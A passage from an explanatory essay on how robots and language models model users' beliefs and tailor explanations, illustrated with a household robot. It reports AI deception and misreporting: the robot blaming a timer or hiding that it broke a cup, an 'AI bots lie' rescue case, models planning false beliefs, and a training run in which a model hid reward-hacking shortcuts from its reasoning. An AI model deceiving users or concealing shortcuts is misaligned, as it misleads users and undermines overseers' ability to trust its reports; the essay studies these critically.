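The researchers also built a benchmark with simulated users who form preferences in this way. Claude Sonnet 4.6 found the right product 94.3% of the time when it received all the preferences at the start. When users had to develop their preferences over five turns, they ended up with the right product only 27.6% of the time. A system that waits to explain until the user's preferences are clear may never explain, because the user needs the explanation to decide.

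Preferences can also change. *HorizonBench* (2026) tests assistants on conversations in which the user's preferences have changed and the assistant's information about them is out of date. If a robot gives equal weight to evidence from every past day, it detects such a change more slowly the longer it has observed the user. Giving old evidence less weight helps it detect changes sooner, but also makes it less certain about everything that has stayed the same.

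A person's values can also change, which makes it unclear which values a robot should serve. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) discusses a proposal by the economist David George to judge such changes by what people want to want. A smoker may crave cigarettes and wish the craving would stop. That wish could change too, but George argues that this rarely causes trouble, as long as the wish doesn't change in step with the craving. If Mara starts skipping the baby's nap, the robot could ask whether she has changed her mind about naps or is just having a bad week.

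### Beliefs about beliefs about beliefs

A second-order estimate covers what Mara believes about the robot. She also has beliefs about that estimate, the robot could estimate those, and so on without end.

Suppose Mara moves the nap from one o'clock to three in the calendar. The robot reads the change, and Mara believes that it has. The robot estimates her belief correctly, finds no false belief to correct, and starts vacuuming at one without saying anything. But Mara assumes the robot thinks she is unsure whether it read the calendar, so she expects it to reassure her. When it says nothing, she decides it must have missed the change and switches it off.

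A robot that stops at two levels can't foresee this, because it has no estimate of what Mara thinks it believes about her. It can predict what she believes before it speaks but may not predict what she will infer from an explanation or from silence.

Adding levels takes much more computation. With ten possible beliefs at each level, three levels give 1,000 combinations and four give 10,000. The little evidence available doesn't suggest that the extra depth would help. Lin and colleagues let the speaker in their flight-booking model also reason about how the listener would interpret a description of the speaker's values, and found no improvement. In Milli and Dragan's data, too, a robot that expected people to teach it did no better than one that took their actions literally. Neither result concerns explanations, where misreading a silence may matter more.

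An easier remedy is for the robot to say, "I've seen that the nap is at three now." If Mara is in the room and answers, each knows that the other has heard, and knows that the other knows it. That one sentence also establishes all the further levels of this shared knowledge, though it sometimes tells her what she already knew.

### The average user and the individual

Much of the evidence for these models comes from averages, and a model can match the average well and still be wrong about Mara. Alanqary and colleagues compared their model with people's average judgments, but the average in the hardest case of the grid experiment does not show that 30% of people got it wrong.

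In an example from *Irrational Random Utility Models* (2024), a company knows how often its customers choose a quiet machine over a fast one. Half of them might be willing to give up a lot of speed for quiet and the other half very little, or all of them might be willing to give up a moderate amount, with half choosing irrationally. The same totals can fit both descriptions, but the company should treat its customers very differently in each case.

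People also differ in what they need explained. In the sweater study by Saracay and colleagues, gender was the only feature that all 25 participants treated the same way. For any other feature, a fixed rule about when to explain would have given some participants an unnecessary explanation or withheld one they needed.

De Font-Reaulx adds that statistics about a population are least reliable in personal situations, which have few precedents. A common compromise is to start from the average and adjust it to the individual. Suppose 80% of users in other homes who switch the robot off halfway through do so because of the noise. Mara does it because the baby is crawling around, and she says so each time. If the robot gives the average the weight of ten observations, after hearing her reason five times it still gives noise a probability of 8 ÷ 15, or 53%. If it gives the average the weight of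 two observations, hearing her reason twice lowers the probability to 1.6 ÷ 4, or 40%. With the lower weight the robot adapts sooner, but two unusual days could also mislead it.

Better models of individuals also reduce their privacy. The most useful observations of Mara include when the baby sleeps, what she tends to forget and when she is too tired to plan. A list of her false beliefs would help the robot explain things to her, but it would help someone take advantage of her just as much. The robot can keep its estimates inside the flat, let her see and delete them, and ask her a question instead of recording her for a month. It would learn more by asking her once how long she thinks a full clean takes than by watching her press the button at a quarter past twelve for thirty more days.

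## Whether a tailored explanation informs the user or only persuades

A robot that keeps a list of a user's false beliefs can work out which sentence would correct them and which would stop the user complaining. These are often different sentences. Ward (2025) writes more generally in *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* that a better theory of mind may help AI agents cooperate with people, but may also help agents deceive and manipulate them. Whether a system learns to cooperate or to deceive and manipulate depends largely on what its designers count as a successful explanation.

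### What counts as success

Suppose the robot assigns only a 20% probability to quiet and vacuums during the nap. Mara, who thinks the robot assigns quiet a 70% probability, asks what went wrong. The robot could give any of three answers.

| The robot's answer | Is Mara satisfied? | Can she predict what it will do at the next nap? | What she does |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sorry, the timer was wrong." (false) | Yes | No, she expects quiet | Resets the timer |
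| "I always vacuum at one." (true) | No | Yes | Moves the vacuuming to three |
| "I put 20% on quiet, so speed won." (true) | No | Yes | Tells it that quiet matters more |

A robot trained on satisfaction ratings would learn to blame the timer. The scout robots chose the form of their explanations using such ratings, which are easy to collect but don't measure whether the user has understood anything.

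Trust is a poor measure for a similar reason. A robot with a bad estimate of Mara's values deserves less trust, so a good explanation should sometimes lower her trust. The lack of a significant effect on trust therefore doesn't count against the scouts' explanations. The justified trust that Akula and colleagues measured avoids this problem only because it is really a measure of prediction.

An advantage of testing prediction is that researchers don't need to know the user's values. They ask the user what the system will do, then see what it does. But "I always vacuum at one" would pass this test if researchers asked only about the next nap. Mara would move the vacuuming, and the robot would still give quiet a 20% weight when choosing a time to run the dishwasher.

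The purpose of explanation in value alignment is to improve the user's corrections. This improvement is also the hardest outcome to measure, because judging a correction requires knowing the user's true values. The researchers in the scout game knew those values because they had assigned them, but nobody can assign Mara's. A robot scored on how well its weights agree with hers could also succeed by persuading her to care less about quiet. In a real home, prediction is probably the best measure available, as long as the questions cover cases other than the one the robot has just explained.

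### Predicting a model from its explanations

One such measure is counterfactual simulatability, which is how well an explanation lets a person predict what the system would do on other inputs. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* used it to test GPT-4's explanations of its own answers. The researchers chose 50 yes-or-no questions that need some background knowledge and wrote or generated seven follow-ups to each. For example, if the original question was whether a cheetah could outrun a car, a follow-up might ask about a sports car.

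The 28 participants had to predict what GPT-4 would answer, whether or not they agreed with it. In the first phase they saw the original question and GPT-4's answer, and in the second they also saw its explanation. Their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a scale from 1 to 5, while their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%.

| How the follow-up differed from the original question | Accuracy without explanation | With explanation |
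|---|---|---|
| It added relevant facts | 76% | 82% |
| It replaced a key word | 76% | 80% |
| It changed a premise | 36% | 40% |
| It changed a quantity, such as "all" to "some" | 82% | 84% |
| GPT-4 wrote it freely | 46% | 47% |
| Llama 3.3 wrote it freely | 58% | 58% |
| GPT-3.5 wrote it freely | 56% | 54% |

With 100 questions in each row, the explanations added about 15 correct predictions in 700, which could easily be chance. Confidence rose by 29% of the scale's range. When a follow-up changed a premise, people did worse than a coin toss, with or without the explanation.

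The participants' comments suggest why. Explanations helped when they contained a rule that also settled the follow-up question, but they could do harm when they contained a plausible detail that didn't determine GPT-4's answer. The paper calls the harmful kind persuasive but not diagnostic. For example, one explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and a participant took this to mean that GPT-4 would judge police officers to be in danger.

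The researchers also had language models make the predictions. Explanations raised accuracy by about 15 points for a stronger model and about 31 for a weaker one. These gains aren't strictly comparable with people's gains, because they cover explanations from three models and the judging models could decline to predict. Still, a designer who tested explanations only on language models could greatly overestimate how much the explanations help people.

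The paper concludes that explanations help users predict a model's behaviour, but its evidence from people is weak. It has stronger evidence that explanations make people more confident, though this may come partly from practice or a second look, since the explanations always appeared in the second phase. The study was also small, used only yes-or-no questions and tested a model that is now several years old. Everyone saw the same explanation of a given answer, so the study can't show whether tailoring it to the reader would have improved accuracy or only raised confidence further.

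### A false statement that would explain the plan

Model reconciliation counts as successful when the system's plan is the best one in the user's updated model, whether or not that model is true. *(When) Can AI Bots Lie?* (Chakraborti and Kambhampati, 2019) gives a case where a lie would meet this standard.

Two teammates are searching a building for victims after an earthquake. One takes a long route because rubble blocks the short one in several places. The other has only the old floor plan, which shows a simple route through a door on the left, and asks about the detour. Mentioning one pile of rubble doesn't explain it, so the first teammate has to list them all to answer honestly. The false statement "The door on the left is blocked" would explain the whole detour at once.

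If there are three piles, the honest explanation contains three facts and the lie contains one. A search for the shortest explanation would pick the lie. Model reconciliation prevents this by restricting the search. It may add only facts that are in the system's own model, M_R, and delete only facts that are not:

added ⊆ M_R, deleted ∩ M_R = ∅.

The search excludes the statement that the door is blocked because it is false in the system's own model. The resulting message is longer, which can matter when communication is poor and people are trapped. But lying about the door can also cause problems, because the teammate may later need it.

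Chakraborti and Kambhampati asked people on Mechanical Turk what they thought of such lies. Forty-nine people imagined telling the lie to a human teammate, 50 judged a robot that told it to a human, and 48 imagined telling it to a robot. Opinion leaned towards approval, most strongly in the group lying to a robot, where about 60% approved. When the researchers added that the teammate would probably find out, approval fell in the other two groups. The participants were judging an imaginary rescue and were not the ones being deceived, so their answers are weak evidence of what Mara would accept.

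The paper compares these lies to the ones doctors have told patients for their own good, and raises the question of what a patient consents to if the doctor hides part of the truth. This is a practical problem for a robot that learns from a user's consent. Suppose Mara's robot weights quiet and speed equally. It proposes vacuuming during the nap and falsely says its new brush makes no noise, so she accepts. With the learning rule and step size from the earlier sweeping example, the weights on quiet and speed move from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.4, 0.6). But she accepted because she thought the plan was quiet, so the lie made the robot's estimate of her values worse.

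The restriction on the search applies to each statement the system makes but not to everything the user goes on to believe, so it doesn't prevent every kind of deception. Sreedharan and colleagues point out that one could call even a minimal explanation a lie by omission, since it may rely on the user's false beliefs to stay short.

The system's own model can also be wrong. *Truthful AI* (2021) distinguishes an honest system, which avoids asserting anything it doesn't believe, from a truthful one, which mostly avoids stating falsehoods, especially ones it could have recognised as likely to be false. If the robot last checked the hall in the morning and tells Mara in the evening that the floor is dry, it is honest but may still be negligent.

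### Changing beliefs without speaking

A system can also mislead someone without saying anything. Mara's robot could vacuum while she is out and leave the brush in the hall so that she thinks it swept. In another of Chakraborti and Kambhampati's scenarios, a searcher without a key blocks a teammate's path so that the teammate has to unlock a door the searcher wants to use.

Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, tested whether language models can plan this kind of influence. A model might have to make a character called Sally believe a ball is in the basket when it is in the box. It couldn't talk to her, but it could move objects and send characters in and out of rooms. One solution was to let Sally see the ball in the basket, send her out, then move the ball to the box.

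The researchers tested 120 goals in each of five settings, including a hotel and a military base, for a total of 600 tasks. Some goals combined two or three beliefs, and some concerned what one character thought another believed. GPT-5 succeeded on about 80% of the tasks. It was the only one of the six models to outperform a group of 40 people, though its results depended more on the setting than the people's did.

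All the models, like the people, were better at producing true beliefs than false ones. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the odds of success were about a sixth as high when the goal included a false belief. Slater and colleagues consider this a positive sign for alignment, but it doesn't show that the models were reluctant to deceive. The researchers set the goals, so the results measure ability, and producing a false belief is harder because the model also has to control what the character doesn't see. The characters also went wherever the model sent them, which Mara would not do. Newer models may be more capable.

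The robot could also put the same skill to good use. It could leave the dishwasher door open so that Mara would know the bottle was inside.

### Modelling the influence openly

Tsoi, Hsiung and colleagues (2026), in *Coadaptive Value Alignment*, a proposal presented at the AAMAS conference on autonomous agents, argue that an agent's actions always influence its user, so the agent should model that influence explicitly. They use a partially observable Markov decision process whose state has two parts. The task state e is visible. The user's internal state p, which includes trust, expectations and comfort, is hidden, and the agent estimates it from cues such as posture and spoken feedback. The agent also models how its actions change p, and its reward has two components:

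R(e, p, a) = ⟨r_task(e, a), r_sat(e, p, a)⟩,

where a is the action, r_task rewards progress on the task and r_sat rewards the user's satisfaction. An agent that noticed falling trust might slow down or explain its movements, and accept that the task would take longer.

Tsoi and colleagues acknowledge that an agent able to improve a person's mental state can use the same means to worsen it, which they call influential inseparability. In their view, the real risk is leaving this influence out of the model, because the agent may then manipulate people to increase its reward without any safeguards. Designers who model the influence can analyse and limit it.

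This is a good argument for modelling p but a weaker one for rewarding satisfaction. As the paper notes, satisfaction depends on how a result compares with what the person expected, and an agent might aim to exceed low expectations. Suppose the robot knows it will finish at two. Mara will be pleasantly surprised if it tells her half past two, but not if it tells her two o'clock. A robot rewarded for her satisfaction would learn to give late estimates, while one rewarded for the accuracy of her expectations would not. The proposal allows r_sat to reward high trust, accurate expectations or positive surprise, depending on the application, so it leaves the most important choice open.

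In the paper's only experiment, a preliminary one, students followed instructions to steer a four-legged robot either competently or incompetently. Observers rated the robot's competence without knowing which instruction the student had, and their ratings correlated with the instructions at 0.69. This confirms that a robot's behaviour affects how people see it, but it doesn't test the framework or any safeguard.

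### The dirty cup

One reply to all these worries is that teaching changes beliefs too. A good teacher estimates what a student believes, chooses examples to suit, and leaves out whatever would confuse them. The parcel robot that showed Mara the detour and Jonas the muddy crossing did the same. So using a user model to change someone's beliefs isn't manipulation in itself, and anyone who objects to manipulation has to say what else distinguishes it from teaching.

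*Explainable Autonomous Robots* (2021) describes a robot that breaks a cup, buys a new one and explains, "because the old cup was dirty." Suppose the cup really was dirty and the robot tells Mara only, "Your old cup was dirty. I've bought you a new one." Both sentences are true, but they leave out that the robot broke the cup. The same paper describes a robot that solves a mathematics problem with a complex formula but explains the solution with a figure, because the figure is easier to follow. A good distinction between informing and manipulating should classify the cup explanation as manipulating and the figure as informing.

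| An explanation informs if... | The cup | The figure |
|---|---|---|
| the system believes every statement in it | Informs | Informs |
| it gives the reason the system actually acted on | Manipulates | Manipulates |
| the system would still give it if the user were about to learn everything | Manipulates | Informs |
| it lets the user predict the system better | Manipulates | Informs |

Sreedharan and colleagues call it a lie when an agent communicates information it knows to be false, which doesn't cover two true sentences. *Truthful AI* defines a lie more narrowly, as a false statement chosen for the speaker's benefit with little or no effort to make it truthful. By that definition, even the original "because the old cup was dirty" might not be a lie if the robot only wanted to spare Mara's feelings.

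One way to separate informing from persuading is to require that an explanation give the robot's actual reason. This rules out the explanation about the cup, since the robot bought a new one because it had broken the old one. But it also rules out the figure, which the robot didn't use to solve the problem. Most people seem to find such a strict standard unnecessary. In the rescue survey, one explanation was that two parts of the building don't connect, which was true but had played no part in the planning. More than half of the group with a human teammate approved of it, and only 15% objected.

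**Discovery.** One test is whether the user would feel deceived on learning what the explanation left out. Mara would if she found the pieces in the bin, but hardly anyone would resent the figure after learning about the formula. The survey participants' answers fit this test, since they were less enthusiastic about lies that the teammate would discover. However, the test depends on how a particular user would react, which the robot can only estimate.

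**Prediction.** A person who has followed the figure should be able to predict the robot's answers to similar problems. If asked what the robot will do with the next dirty cup, Mara might say that it will buy another, when in fact it will wash it. This test is the most practical because it replaces a guess about Mara's feelings with a question she can answer. But the result depends on the question, as it did with GPT-4's explanations. If asked only whether the robot replaces broken cups, she might well be right.

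Mara herself could also question the robot. *Truthful AI* calls this truthfulness amplification, asking a truthful system further questions to find out whether an earlier statement was misleading. Asking "Was anything else wrong with the cup?" would be enough, but she would have to suspect something first.

None of these lines deals well with pressure on a user's values. Suppose the robot explains every plan accurately and always mentions how much longer quiet cleaning takes. Mara could predict it perfectly, resent nothing, and gradually come to care less about quiet. Perhaps she now understands how much time quiet cleaning takes, or perhaps she is just tired of hearing about it. A test of her beliefs about the robot wouldn't distinguish these cases. Letting her set her weights before she hears the robot's arguments and again a week later would at least help her see the change.

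### Whether there is a true account to tailor

The cup example was easy to judge because we know why the robot bought a new one. A robot that plans with explicit weights has a record of its reasons and can choose which of them to tell Mara. A language model's explanation of its answer is just more generated text, which may not match the process that produced the answer. Fitting that explanation to Mara's beliefs could make a false account more convincing.

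A language model may not have beliefs it could report. Ward suggests describing an AI system in terms of beliefs and goals as far as that is useful. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested how useful it is. They gave models 500 cases in each of three areas: whether a patient should have a test for kidney disease, whether a player in the game Werewolf was the werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment would produce a higher result.

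For each case they posed 16 different questions. Some asked for a probability, some for a decision, and some offered a bet. If a model acts on a belief, a single number z between 0 and 1 should predict all of its answers. For a yes-or-no decision, they used the formula

logit P(yes) = a + b × logit(z), where logit(z) = ln(z ÷ (1 − z)).

Here a and b describe how the model responds to a particular question, including how much confidence it requires to answer yes. A model can assign an event a 60% probability, reject a bet that is favourable at that probability, and still fit the formula, as long as it is equally cautious about all such bets.

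The researchers inferred z from some of a model's answers and used it to predict the others. For highly capable models, the predictions ranked answers correctly about 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Results were much worse for less capable models. Asking a model for a probability was a fairly good way to measure z, especially with the most capable models.

So if a capable model tells Mara that the baby is probably asleep, the model is likely to act accordingly. But the study covers only beliefs about yes-or-no facts. A model could have a consistent belief about whether the baby is asleep and still give a false reason for vacuuming.

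Training can also make a system's account of itself less truthful. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes an example from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Google examined a run in which training acted directly on a model's written reasoning, and measured how often the model took shortcuts (ways to get a high score without doing the task as intended). Words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end.

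If the 26% rise was in the number of shortcuts, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number the model didn't mention rose from 11 to 46. Anyone who judged the model by its reasoning would have thought it was improving. In a comparable run where the training process no longer had access to the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, so the pressure on the reasoning probably caused the model to mention shortcuts less often. The evidence comes from one small run that wasn't part of any released model, but the comparison makes it fairly convincing.

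Training Mara's robot on her satisfaction ratings could have the same effect. Hearing "I put speed first" annoys her, so the robot could improve its score by no longer mentioning speed while still vacuuming during the nap. A better design would use her annoyance to lower the weight on speed, but would not use her ratings to train how the robot reports that weight.
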